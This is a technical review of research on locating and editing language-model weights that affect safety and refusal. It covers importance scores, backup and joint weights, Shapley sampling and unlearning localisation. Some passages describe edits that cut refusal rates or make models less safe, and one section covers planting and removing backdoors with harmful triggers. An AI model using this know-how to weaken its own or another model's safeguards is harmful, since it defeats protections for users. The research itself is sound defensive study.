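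When Eswar and colleagues edited the rows with the highest mean activation, the model became less safe, and its refusal rate on hate prompts fell from 48.8% to 12.4%. They explain that these rows were simply very active and included some that support refusal. Mean activation was the closest score in this safety test to magnitude times activation, which wasn't tested.

Magnitude times activation would probably have failed in the same way, because both scores are unsigned and they ranked rows similarly in the language test (correlation 0.88). This wasn't tested, though, and a different contrast between harmful and harmless data might have changed the result.

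Edits based on relevance propagation and integrated gradients both worked on hate prompts, although the two methods chose largely different rows. Relevance propagation doesn't satisfy implementation invariance, so a method can violate that axiom and still support a successful edit. Integrated gradients produced more refusals in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller LLaMA models, but the two methods split the comparisons on the larger models.

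### Does zeroing push the model too far from its training?

A network with many of its rows set to zero may enter states it never reached in training. Its failures could then come from these unfamiliar states rather than from the loss of what the rows normally do. In feature attribution, some researchers deal with this problem by retraining the network after each removal. Eswar and colleagues do not retrain, but they give several reasons why unfamiliar states don't explain their results.

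In the language test, they take the perplexity after zeroing the top-ranked rows and subtract the perplexity after zeroing the bottom-ranked rows. Both edits zero the same number of rows, so they argue that any general disruption cancels out. As confirmation, they point out that selecting rows at random gives a difference near zero or below.

This reply is weak because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. Once a model has collapsed, small differences in loss become enormous differences in perplexity. On Gemma-3-12B, random selection gave a difference in perplexity of about −3 billion, while relevance propagation gave +2.4 million. A measure this noisy can't reliably cancel a shock. The low perplexities after zeroing the bottom rows are much better evidence, since a model that still predicts text well has not been badly disrupted.

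The replies about the safety test are more convincing. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer did not produce the same rise in refusals. The hate and crime edits also left perplexity within a few points of the original and rarely caused refusals of matched harmless prompts, so the edits did not simply break the model.

The objection matters less to someone who plans to release the zeroed model, but it still limits what the test shows about the original model. Even if zeroing a row leads to more refusals, that row may not be why the original model complied.

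### Scoring weights by their effect on a safety judge

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, compare scores for single weights. Their own score starts from an expected safety value:

S(θ) = average of s(y) over harmful prompts x and the model's replies y

where θ is the list of all weights and s(y) is the probability that a separate judge model gives to the reply being safe. The Expected Safety Impact of weight i is

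ESI_i = |σ_i · ∂S/∂θ_i|

where σ_i is a standard deviation that estimates how much the weight is likely to change.

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, and a tiny change in a weight either leaves a choice unchanged or switches it abruptly, so the gradient can't be computed directly through these choices. Qi and colleagues replace each chosen token with a mixture of tokens concentrated almost entirely on one. They pass this mixture to the judge through a table that matches identical tokens in the two models' vocabularies. The gradient can then be computed from the judge's verdict back to the weights.

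Unlike the likelihood of a fixed refusal, this harm measure is based on what the model writes, so it doesn't depend on one wording. The judge's mistakes still affect it, but two different judges gave nearly the same results.

The factor σ_i is less clear. A weight has only one value in a finished model, so its standard deviation must come from a group of weights, such as the matrix it belongs to. Every weight in the group then has the same σ, so the score ranks them by gradient alone. Rescaling a whole matrix would leave the scores unchanged, because σ grows as the gradient shrinks. Rescaling a single hidden unit would barely alter σ, so the scores of its weights would change.

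To compare the rankings, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top-scoring weights of eight models and measured how often each model fully carried out harmful requests. They counted a reply only if another model gave it the highest of five grades for harmful compliance, so gibberish would not count. The table shows results for 1% of the weights, with averages calculated from their figures:

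| Weights disturbed | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B, base version | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 55.1% | 18.9% |
| Random | 15.6% | 55.1% | 19.4% |
| Magnitude times activation | 36.8% | 55.4% | 30.2% |
| Weight times gradient | 37.6% | 56.0% | 32.5% |
| Expected Safety Impact | 59.1% | 78.5% | 50.1% |

Weights that score high on magnitude times activation therefore matter more for safety than random weights, at least in models with safety training, and almost as much as those that score high on weight times gradient. However, noise of a given size on a weight disturbs its output in proportion to the activation entering it, so adding noise to weights with very active inputs would do more damage than adding it to random ones, even if those weights had no special role in safety. A control set matched on input activation as well as number of weights could separate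 these explanations.

The test also suits Expected Safety Impact particularly well, because if the noise on weight i has a typical size of σ_i, the score is exactly the typical first-order change in S. Weight times gradient instead estimates the effect of zeroing a weight. The two scores also use different harm measures, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the judge or the factor σ produced the improvement.

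Even Expected Safety Impact doesn't fully explain why safety fell in all eight models. Random noise is as likely to push a weight in a safe direction as in an unsafe one, so to first order the average change in S is zero. Most of the drop must have come from larger, nonlinear disruption, which the score doesn't estimate.

### Repairing and preserving safety

To repair models that lacked safety training, Qi and colleagues then trained only the 1% of weights ranked highest by their score, using 800 examples of safe replies. On Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful requests that the model fully carried out fell from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% lowered it only to 32.7%, while training every weight lowered it to 4.0%. The paper also gives 9.1% and 35.0% for what appears to be the same comparison between chosen and random weights, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap is large either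 way.

Full training also reduced the model's scores in reasoning, knowledge and programming, while training the chosen 1% left them almost unchanged.

To preserve safety, they fine-tuned safety-trained models on ordinary tasks but changed only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights. After arithmetic training, Llama-3-8B fully carried out 15.6% of harmful requests, up from 15.0%. Training a random 10% instead raised the figure to 26.1%. Arithmetic accuracy was nearly the same, at 78.0% and 77.8%, so the restriction to low-scoring weights did not reduce performance on the new task.

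These results show that the ranking is useful for both the highest and lowest scores, but not that an editor needs this particular score. Qi and colleagues did not repeat the repair or preservation experiments with weights chosen by magnitude times activation or weight times gradient. An unsigned score is also less of a problem for training than for deletion.

### Testing components before scaling them

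Chu and colleagues ran causal tests before they chose an edit. They worked with pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a request for help making a bomb or a model. They call an attention head a detection head if it pays more attention to the word that differs when that word is harmful. They also computed a refusal direction d at each layer, which is the average difference between the model's internal state while refusing and while answering. Each MLP unit then gets the score

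c_k = ā_k · (w_k · d)

where ā_k is its average activation on replies to harmful prompts and w_k is its column of output weights. They score refusal heads in the same way, by how strongly their output points along d.

Unlike the score that Shi and colleagues use, this one depends on both the size and the direction of a unit's output. It also has a sign, although it needs no gradient. But d only describes how internal states differ between refusals and answers. A unit could write along d without affecting the final reply, so the causal tests are needed to check whether it does.

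Chu and colleagues first deleted the top-scoring detection heads or MLP units and measured how much the refusal heads still wrote along d. That amount fell sharply, while deleting the same number of random components hardly changed it. The experiment did not show whether detection heads feed refusal heads or both depend on something earlier.

They therefore swapped only the detection heads' output between the two runs of a pair. In five of six models, putting the neutral output into the harmful run closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in refusal-head contribution, and the reverse swap closed 39.4% to 70.6%. In LLaMA-3 the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%, so the route seems to matter much less there.

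A further deletion test measured LLaMA-3's replies instead of internal signals like these. Deleting 1% of the highest-scoring components cut the share of safe replies under attack from 75% to 2%.

They then strengthened the components permanently by doubling the output weights of the selected heads and, in some models, multiplying those of the selected MLP units by 1.5. The gain in safe replies reported earlier held when attackers re-optimised their prompts against the edited models. It ranged from 8 percentage points in Guanaco to 40 in Qwen2.5. Refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous rose in five of the six models, most in Mistral, from 31.6% to 48.3%.

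The causal tests made the choice of components much more credible, but they didn't determine how far to scale them. In Qwen3, doubling the selected detection and refusal heads made 94% of replies safe under attack. Quadrupling the detection heads while still doubling the refusal heads reduced this to 2%. A component can support refusal at its normal strength and disrupt it when amplified too far, so an editor has to test the actual change as well as the component. The random controls apply to the deletions, while the scaling is compared mainly with the original model and partial versions of the edit, so these comparisons don't show how much scaling random components would achieve.

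### Refusing and being unable to help

Most of these edits change whether a model refuses, which is only one way to reduce harmful output. Eswar and colleagues count refusals, but a model that refuses more often may still be able to write the harmful answer. Chu and colleagues count replies that a classifier labels safe, which could include useless ones. Qi and colleagues measure harmful compliance most directly, but their noise test shows only that disturbing certain weights makes a model less safe, not which weights produce the harmful content.

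*Antidote* is still the closest test of that question for magnitude times activation, and there scores from harmless data worked almost as well as scores from harmful data. Together with the noise test, this result supports the claim that high-scoring weights carry signals that safety depends on, but not that they are specifically responsible for harmful output.

The evidence is better for signed scores because Eswar and colleagues used layer-matched controls and Orgad and colleagues made much smaller deletions.

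A more decisive experiment would compute both kinds of score on harmful replies, delete the same number of highest-scoring weights under each, and compare each deletion with deleting random weights matched for layer, magnitude and input activity. It would also need to start the model's reply with a few words of compliance, because a model that refuses may still be able to give the answer.

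## What if several weights do the same job?

An exact ablation effect is the change caused by removing one weight from a model and keeping all the others. Safety edits change many weights at once, and weights can compensate for each other or depend on each other. An editor can therefore choose the wrong set of weights even after measuring each weight's effect exactly.

### Two weights, two cases

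Consider two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and a harm measure H that is 1 when the model gives a harmful answer and 0 when it doesn't. If the weights are backups for each other, either one is enough for the harmful answer:

H = a + b − a·b

Zeroing one of them leaves H at 1, so each has an ablation effect of 0, yet zeroing both lowers H to 0. If the harmful answer instead requires both weights, then

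H = a·b

Zeroing either weight now lowers H by 1. The two effects add up to 2, but zeroing both weights lowers H by only 1. Weight times gradient gives the same numbers as exact ablation, 0 for each backup weight and 1 for each joint weight.

The Shapley value averages a weight's contribution over every order in which the weights could switch on. With backups, whichever weight switches on first raises H from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. With joint weights, the first adds nothing and the second raises H to 1. Each weight comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is ½ in both cases. Integrated gradients give the same values.

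These values add up correctly, but the two cases need different edits. To remove the harm, the editor has to zero both backups. Zeroing only one may reduce utility without reducing the harm. With joint weights, zeroing one is enough, and the editor can pick the one that matters less for utility.

For a pair of weights, the Shapley value is the average of two effects. One is the effect of zeroing the weight while the other is present, and the other is the effect of restoring it while the other is absent. The average hides the difference between the cases:

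| | Backups | Joint weights | Independent weights, H = a/2 + b/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in H when zeroing one | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Rise in H when restoring one to a model with neither | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Fall in H when zeroing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Weights to zero to remove all harm | both | either one | both |

The problem gets worse with larger groups of weights. Sundararajan and Najmi note that when a function is the product of three variables that all equal 1, each variable gets ⅓, even though setting any one of them to 0 makes the product 0. Likewise, a hundred weights that are all needed for a behavior would get 0.01 each, but so would a hundred weights that can each produce it alone. A score of 0.01 could therefore mean that deleting one weight is enough to remove the behavior or that all hundred must be deleted.

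Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem with backups to a theory of causation that most interpretability research assumes. On this theory, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. In what philosophers call overdetermination, two causes are each enough to produce the effect. The effect then depends on neither, so a test that removes one component at a time misses both.

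### Removing and restoring

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies the same arrangements in circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. It calls backups an OR gate, joint components an AND gate and independent contributions an ADDER gate. Removing connections from a working model finds all of an AND gate but only part of an OR gate, and restoring connections to a disrupted model does the reverse. Most existing methods only remove connections, so they miss some of the backups.

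A search that removes connections one after another finds only part of an OR gate. It discards the first backup as useless, and the other then becomes essential. A gradient computed on the intact model finds neither backup. Chen and colleagues therefore run one search that removes connections and one that restores them. Connections that only removal finds belong to AND gates, those that only restoration finds to OR gates, and those that both find to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

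An editor can do something similar with a shortlist of weight groups by zeroing the whole list and then restoring one group at a time. For 1,000 groups this takes about 1,000 runs, while testing every pair would take 499,500. If H stays high with the whole list zeroed, a backup probably exists outside the list.

Both arrangements are likely to occur in real models. Chen and colleagues report that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, and that AND gates often connect different functions that are all necessary. To give a harmful answer, a model plausibly needs both the relevant knowledge and a tendency to comply with the request, but it may have several ways to retrieve that knowledge.

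### Necessary sets and sufficient sets

A set of weights is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when everything else under test is removed. A single backup is sufficient but not necessary, and a single joint weight is necessary but not sufficient.

An editor who wants to delete a behaviour needs a necessary set. Chen and colleagues' reasoning implies that the smallest such set contains every connection in the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate. An editor who wants to preserve a behaviour, for example by freezing the weights behind refusal during fine-tuning, needs something closer to a sufficient set. The smallest sufficient set contains every connection in the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. A ranking that works well for deletion may therefore work poorly for choosing which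 weights to freeze.

Eswar and colleagues use "sufficient" and "necessary" differently. They call their rows sufficient because zeroing them is enough to make the model refuse. In the terms used here, those rows are necessary for compliance. When they decline to claim necessity, they mean that zeroing other sets of rows might work just as well.

### Different rows, same refusal

Eswar and colleagues' results show that different sets of rows can work. For each of four models and five subjects, they compared the top 1% of rows under relevance propagation with the top 1% under integrated gradients. The overlap (intersection over union) was only 3% to 6%, so the two lists shared about 6% to 11% of their rows. A random list overlapped by about 0.5%. Yet edits based on either method made LLaMA-3.1-8B refuse more than 80% of hate prompts. These edits zeroed 2% and 0.5% of the rows, so the overlap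 at 1% is only a rough guide to how many rows the edited sets shared.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, in the sense that many small edits can produce it. Zeroing either set of rows was enough to make the model refuse, so neither set could make up for the loss of the other. This redundancy is therefore different from having backups for compliance, which would keep the model compliant after one set was zeroed.

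A simple threshold could explain this. Suppose ten rows each add 1 to the logit for complying, and the logit for refusing is 7. The logit gap is 3, so the model complies. Zeroing any four rows lowers the gap to −1, so the model refuses. Two editors could therefore each zero four rows, with no rows in common, and both succeed. Zeroing a single row wouldn't change the reply, but it would lower the gap by 1, which is another reason to use the gap as the harm measure.

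The two methods may also interrupt the same process at different depths. For the hate prompts on LLaMA-3.1-8B, 44% of the rows that relevance propagation scored highest were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of those that integrated gradients scored highest were in the first third.

Some of the rows that only one method chose mattered to the model. In the language test on the same model, Eswar and colleagues took each method's 30% selection and removed the rows that the other method had also selected. Zeroing the rows that only relevance propagation ranked highest raised perplexity to 3.3 million, compared with 1.5 million for a selection that averaged the two rankings. Zeroing the rows that only relevance propagation ranked lowest gave a perplexity of 28, compared with 66 for the averaged selection. Perplexities in the millions show only that the model has collapsed, and removing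 the shared rows may have left fewer to zero, which would make the result for the lowest-ranked rows look better. Eswar and colleagues didn't test the exclusive rows on refusal. Still, the collapse suggests that an editor who keeps only the rows on which two methods agree may discard important ones.

Calling a set of weights "the" safety weights requires evidence that no edit avoiding the set works nearly as well, not just that deleting the set changes the model's safety. An editor could look for this evidence by excluding the set and repeating the search among the remaining weights. If several sets work, two papers that identify different weights in the same model may both be right. Li and colleagues found that the selected weights were unstable across safety datasets, which could be because the scores are unreliable or because several sets work equally well. Distinguishing these explanations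 requires editing the model with each selection.

### Adding second derivatives

One way to account for interactions is to extend the first-order estimate. If an editor zeroes a set S of weights, the change in H is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Σ_i W_i·g_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j W_i·W_j·K_ij

where i and j run over the weights in S, g_i is the gradient of H for weight i, and K_ij is the second derivative of H with respect to weights i and j. For the backups, both gradients are 0 and K_ab is −1, so the estimate for zeroing both is 0 − 1 = −1. For the joint weights, both gradients are 1 and K_ab is +1, which gives −2 + 1 = −1. Both estimates are exact, and the sign of K_ab distinguishes the two cases.

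The estimate fails again when three weights act jointly. If H = a·b·c and all three weights equal 1, the estimated change from zeroing all of them is −3 + 3 = 0, but H falls by 1. The number of second derivatives is also a problem, since a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ of them.

Pruning methods reduce this computation in different ways. Optimal Brain Damage assumes that training has brought the gradient of the loss close to zero and ignores interactions between different weights. Its score is ½·K_ii·W_i², with K now computed from the training loss, so it needs only one second derivative per weight. In the two-weight examples, the same score computed from H would be 0 for every weight.

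Its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the interactions and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. Its score is

W_i² / (2·[K⁻¹]_ii)

where K⁻¹ is the inverse of the whole matrix, which is far too large to compute for a language model. SparseGPT makes the idea practical by using its matrix of dot products between a layer's inputs instead, since all rows of the layer can share it. With 4,096 inputs it has about 17 million entries. But it covers only interactions between weights that feed the same output, so it misses backups in different layers.

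In pruning, compensation helps the remaining weights take over the deleted weight's work. A safety editor doesn't want them to take over harmful work, so any compensation should be computed on harmless data, to protect utility, and the editor should then check that it hasn't restored the harmful behaviour.

### Averaging over random orders

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimate Shapley values for the filters of image classifiers. A filter is a unit that responds to one pattern anywhere in an image. To remove a filter, they replace its output with its average over a set of images. There are far too many combinations of filters to test, so they sample:

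1. They put the filters in a random order and remove them one by one, crediting each with the resulting drop in accuracy.
2. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, they stop and give the remaining filters no credit for that order.
3. They repeat this with new orders and keep a running average and a confidence interval for each filter.
4. They continue sampling only filters that might still belong on either side of the cutoff for the top 100.

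The last step uses an idea from bandit algorithms, which direct more trials to options whose ranking is still uncertain. On a small network, this step cut the number of samples to 8.7% of what plain sampling needed.

In their main experiment, Ghorbani and Zou ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Removing the top 10 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. They also ranked filters by their importance for recognising particular objects, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values hurt recognition more than removing those with the largest individual ablation effects, which is direct evidence that interactions between filters matter when choosing a set.

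Ghorbani and Zou used the signs of the scores to choose which filters to remove when repairing a network. A network trained to tell men from women in photographs correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women. After they removed the filters with the most negative contributions to accuracy on a balanced set of faces, that figure rose to 81.9% without retraining. In another test, removing 16 filters reduced the success rate of an attack on Inception-v3 from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. They warn that an attacker who knows which filters were removed could still design a new attack.

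Backups can also get low Shapley values when the rest of the network is fragile. Removing about a tenth of Inception-v3's filters at random breaks it. Suppose for simplicity that accuracy holds until exactly that point and then collapses. Two backups receive credit only if both are in the first tenth of the removal order, which has a probability of about 1%. Two joint filters receive credit if at least one is in the first tenth, which has a probability of 19%. Each backup would therefore score about one nineteenth as much as each joint filter. The equal values of ½ apply to a pair considered alone, and in a whole network the backups may rank too low for an editor to find them.

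The method also takes a lot of compute. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes for Inception-v3, which took 21 hours on 100 machines. LLaMA-3.1-8B has about 80 times as many rows as Inception-v3 has filters, and each forward pass takes far more compute. Sampling might still be practical for LLaMA's roughly one thousand attention heads, but not for individual weights.

### Optimising the whole set

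A third approach searches directly for a set of weights that does what the editor wants when zeroed. Suppose the editor minimises H plus 0.1 for each weight zeroed. With backups, the total is 1 if neither weight is zeroed, 1.1 if one is and 0.2 if both are, so the best choice is to zero both. With joint weights, the totals are 1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the best choice is to zero only one. This approach finds the right action in each case without scoring weights individually.

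*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It gives each unit a switch and trains all the switches together by gradient descent. The model runs with each switch fully on or off, but the gradient calculation treats the switches as continuous. In the backdoor experiments, each unit is one output of a linear layer, as in the work of Eswar and colleagues.

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave as an attacker wants. Yu and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, and then trained two sets of switches. They trained one set to preserve the model's normal answers while stopping the trigger from working, and the other to produce the triggered behaviour with as few units as possible. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, one trigger raised the rate of harmful answers to 90.6%. Turning off 0.13% of the units lowered it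 to 5.5%, with the same result on a different collection of requests. Accuracy on arithmetic fell from 72.6% to 70.9%.

Yu and colleagues test each set of units both by removing it and by running it alone. Removing 0.42% of the units was enough to stop another backdoor, which made LLaMA refuse every triggered request, but a set that could produce the backdoor alone needed about 1.7% of the units. This pattern is expected when a behaviour needs many components together, because removing a few breaks the behaviour but producing it requires all of them.

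They also argue that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities, but their result shows only that a small deletion can disable it. Their evidence is that the standalone set and the cleaned model shared only 1.7% of all units. The standalone set itself was about that size, so nearly all of its units remained in the cleaned model.

The search takes much less compute than sampling Shapley values. Yu and colleagues trained the switches on 100 examples for 100 rounds, or about 10,000 example passes, each with a backward pass as well as a forward one. A simple score takes only one round, and the search must be repeated for each new harm measure.

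Gradient descent can also fail to find the best set. In the formula for two backups, the gradient for each is zero while the other is on, so a search that starts from the intact model gets no signal to turn either off. Arora and colleagues train with varying numbers of components switched off, which can expose the search to cases where one backup is missing. A failed search can also look successful. When Yu and colleagues dropped the strict on-or-off rule during training, the backdoor's success rate still fell to zero, but so did accuracy on arithmetic, because the model had collapsed.

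### Judging a score by its set

An editor should judge an importance score by the effect of the whole set of weights it selects. Accurate scores for single weights don't guarantee a good edit and aren't strictly required for one. To test a score, the editor should zero all the weights in a set of the size they intend to use, then compare the effect on harm and utility with that of matched controls.

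Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects also helps to reveal interactions. For the backups, the individual falls in H sum to 0, but the joint fall is 1. For the joint weights, the individual falls sum to 2, but the joint fall is again 1. These two patterns can cancel out in a larger set, so the editor should make the same comparison for smaller groups too.

The editor can then try to shrink the edit by restoring one group at a time, zeroing it again only if harm returns. With joint weights, this restores one of the two and recovers whatever utility it provided, while with backups, both stay at zero.

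## Does finding the responsible weights tell you where to edit?

Accurately measuring the effect of zeroing a weight shows how much that weight contributes to the behaviour now. But the weights that contribute most may not be the best ones to retrain or overwrite, even in a model with only two weights.

Suppose the harm measure is H = w₁ + 5·w₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.1, so H = 1.5. Zeroing w₁ lowers H by 1 and zeroing w₂ lowers it by 0.5, so an editor who can zero only one weight should choose w₁. Training moves each weight against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ falls by 0.1, which lowers H by 0.1, while w₂ falls by 0.5, which lowers H by 2.5. An editor who can train only one weight should therefore choose w₂, even if w₂ starts at zero and contributes nothing to H.

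One first-order formula covers all these edits. It multiplies the gradient of H by the change that the edit makes to the weight:

| Edit | Change to the weight | Estimated change in H |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | −W | −W · ∂H/∂W |
| Multiplying by c | (c − 1)·W | (c − 1)·W · ∂H/∂W |
| Restoring an earlier value | W_old − W | (W_old − W) · ∂H/∂W |
| One training step of size η in direction −u | −η·u | −η·u · ∂H/∂W |

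Signed weight times gradient is the right score for the first row, apart from its sign. It gives the same ranking in the second row when c is below 1, but it can give the wrong ranking in the other two rows.

The effect of the edit in the last row also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by c, and compensating in the next layer, divides their gradients by c, so a plain gradient step on them changes H by 1/c² as much. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore respond differently to the same training step. A score for training should reflect that difference, but a score for zeroing should be the same for both networks.

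### Overwriting a fact away from where the model keeps it

Researchers first ran into this problem when editing facts. ROME, an editing method, changes one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt. Its designers chose the layer with causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the model's internal states. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
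2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Copy the recorded states from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If restoring the original activations at certain layers, after the prompt has been corrupted, brings back much of the correct answer's probability, those layers evidently carry information about the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they are also the best layers to edit. The study used the editing method ROME to insert false answers at different layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for 652 facts the model already knew. It measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

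At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. However, ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain.

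Hase and colleagues avoided most of that problem with a broader test, which compared four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, on an artificial task that copied the tracing procedure by training the model to answer correctly despite the noise. Tracing hardly helped with erasing a fact, which is closer to what a safety editor does.

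Their explanation is that information builds up across many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing may correctly show where a fact travels through the model without showing where to edit. The experiments test whole layers of two older models on short factual prompts, and tracing measures internal states instead of weights. Defenders of localisation, the search for the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, could therefore reply that a more accurate method would have better predicted how well the edits worked.

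### Planting facts in known weights

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested that reply by making the location certain. The study looked at unlearning, which trains a model to lose some information and keep the rest. The data were 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictitious authors, and the model had to forget a tenth of them. The researchers edited value vectors, which are the output-weight columns of MLP units.

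They first tried three published ways of locating the facts, training only the tenth of value vectors that each method ranked highest. To compare the methods, they plotted forgetting against retention throughout training and measured the area under the curve. On LLaMA-3.1-8B the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525, while randomly chosen vectors scored 0.529. On OLMo2-7B the methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542, while random vectors scored 0.582.

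Since the published methods might simply have found the wrong vectors, Lee and colleagues then planted the facts themselves:

1. They trained all the weights on the facts to retain.
2. They chose a random tenth of the value vectors and trained only those on the facts to forget.
3. They unlearned those facts by training either the same vectors or an equally large random set of other vectors.

Four unlearning objectives, two models and two measures of success gave 16 comparisons, each averaged over five runs. Training the true location did better in nine and training the wrong location in seven. No difference was statistically significant (lowest p = 0.31).

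Perhaps the objectives made poor use of the right location because they depend only on the model's final outputs. To check, Lee and colleagues instead trained each MLP layer to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never been trained on the facts to be forgotten. The wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones.

Five runs may be too few to detect a small advantage, and training has a lot of freedom when it can change a tenth of the value vectors. Facts planted in a restricted set of weights may also behave differently from facts that a model learns with all its weights. But the experiment is good evidence that knowing where the facts are stored brings no large benefit when the aim is only to stop a model from producing them.

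Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted information at a finer scale and also tried to recover it after unlearning. They took 1,200 synthetic profiles from an existing collection, containing details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the individual weights in most of the model, with no overlap between groups. During training, text about a group's profiles could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorise the data well enough.

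Three of the groups were for forgetting and three for retention. Boglioni and colleagues ran three existing unlearning methods on models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then checked which weights had changed. They report an AUC, which here is the probability that a random weight from the true location shows more evidence of targeted change than a random weight from elsewhere. A value of 0.5 is chance. They also built an oracle, a method that receives the true location and may change only those weights. These are the results for email addresses on the smaller model:

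| Method | AUC | Tokens still correct, addresses to forget | Tokens still correct, answers to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

The existing methods scored close to chance even though Boglioni and colleagues gave each one the most favourable of several ways to measure change. The oracle's AUC is high by design, so the interesting result is how well it forgot. On the larger model, MemFlex forgot equally well, with both methods leaving 1.6% of the email tokens correct, but MemFlex's AUC was only 0.500. A method can therefore suppress an answer very well without concentrating its changes on the weights that store it.

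The oracle's advantage was clearer when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the information. They fine-tuned each edited model on other personal data it had memorised, then prompted it repeatedly and counted how many of 100 profiles leaked at least once. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses on both models. SimNPO did equally well for phone and driving licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model.

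Part of the oracle's success may come from its training objective, gradient difference, which makes the answers to forget less likely and the answers to retain more likely. The other methods use different objectives, and Boglioni and colleagues report no run that applies gradient difference to an equally large random set of weights. Lee and colleagues did include a random set, but they judged forgetting by what the model could still output. Combining the two designs would show whether editing the right location makes information harder to recover.

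The planted weights would also make a good test for importance scores. Magnitude times activation should do badly, because the activation factor can't distinguish planted weights from other weights on the same input. Magnitude probably won't help much either, since the classifier Boglioni and colleagues used to detect the planted sets scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. The AUC for magnitude times activation should therefore be near 0.5, but this is only a prediction.

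### Scoring the planned change

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested a localisation score against a known location. They planted synthetic facts in either Qwen2.5-7B's own weights or a low-rank adapter, and their score identified which with an AUC of 0.981. They then unlearned each of 36 facts twice, once by training the model's own weights and once by training the adapter, with about 6 million trainable values each time.

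Training the adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. Training the place where the fact was stored gave the better result for only 17, or 47%. If half the facts were stored in each place, as the paired design suggests, the adapter's advantage explains why this figure is close to chance, since always training where the fact is stored would mean choosing the worse place about half the time. The experiment shows that one part of a model can be so much easier to train that where a fact is stored hardly matters. It is weaker evidence about how to choose between parts that are equally easy to train.

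Qian and colleagues therefore propose scoring a group of weights by what the planned training step would do to it. Their Intervention Score works as follows:

1. Compute the direction u of the first unlearning step, so that a small step changes the weights from θ to θ − η·u.
2. Choose four sets of test examples: information to forget (F), information to retain (R), other behaviour to protect (P) and neutral text (N). Compute the gradient g_q of a loss on each set q.
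3. For each group of weights, multiply the entries of g_q and u that belong to the group, add up the products and reverse the sign. The result, e_q, estimates how fast the loss on set q would change if only that group took the step.
4. Combine the four estimates into one score:

s = (e_F − max(e_R, e_P, 0)) / (|e_N| + ε)

5. Rank the groups by s and select from the top until the limit on trainable weights is reached.

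A positive e_F means useful forgetting, and a positive e_R or e_P means damage. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose one group has e_F = 6, e_R = 5, e_P = 1 and e_N = 1. Ignoring ε, it scores (6 − 5)/1 = 1. A second group with e_F = 3, e_R = −1, e_P = 0 and e_N = 0.5 scores 3/0.5 = 6. The second group ranks higher because editing it is predicted to cause forgetting without damage.

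Step 3 is the last row of the table of edits. Replacing η·u with W turns that row into signed weight times gradient, so the Intervention Score extends the same first-order idea to training. The division in step 4 is harder to justify. A third group with e_F = 0.01, no predicted damage and e_N = 0.001 would score 10 and outrank the second group, although it contributes only 1/300 as much forgetting. The scores also don't add up to a prediction for the whole edit. And u ignores how common optimisers adjust the step for each weight, so the real first step may point in a different direction.

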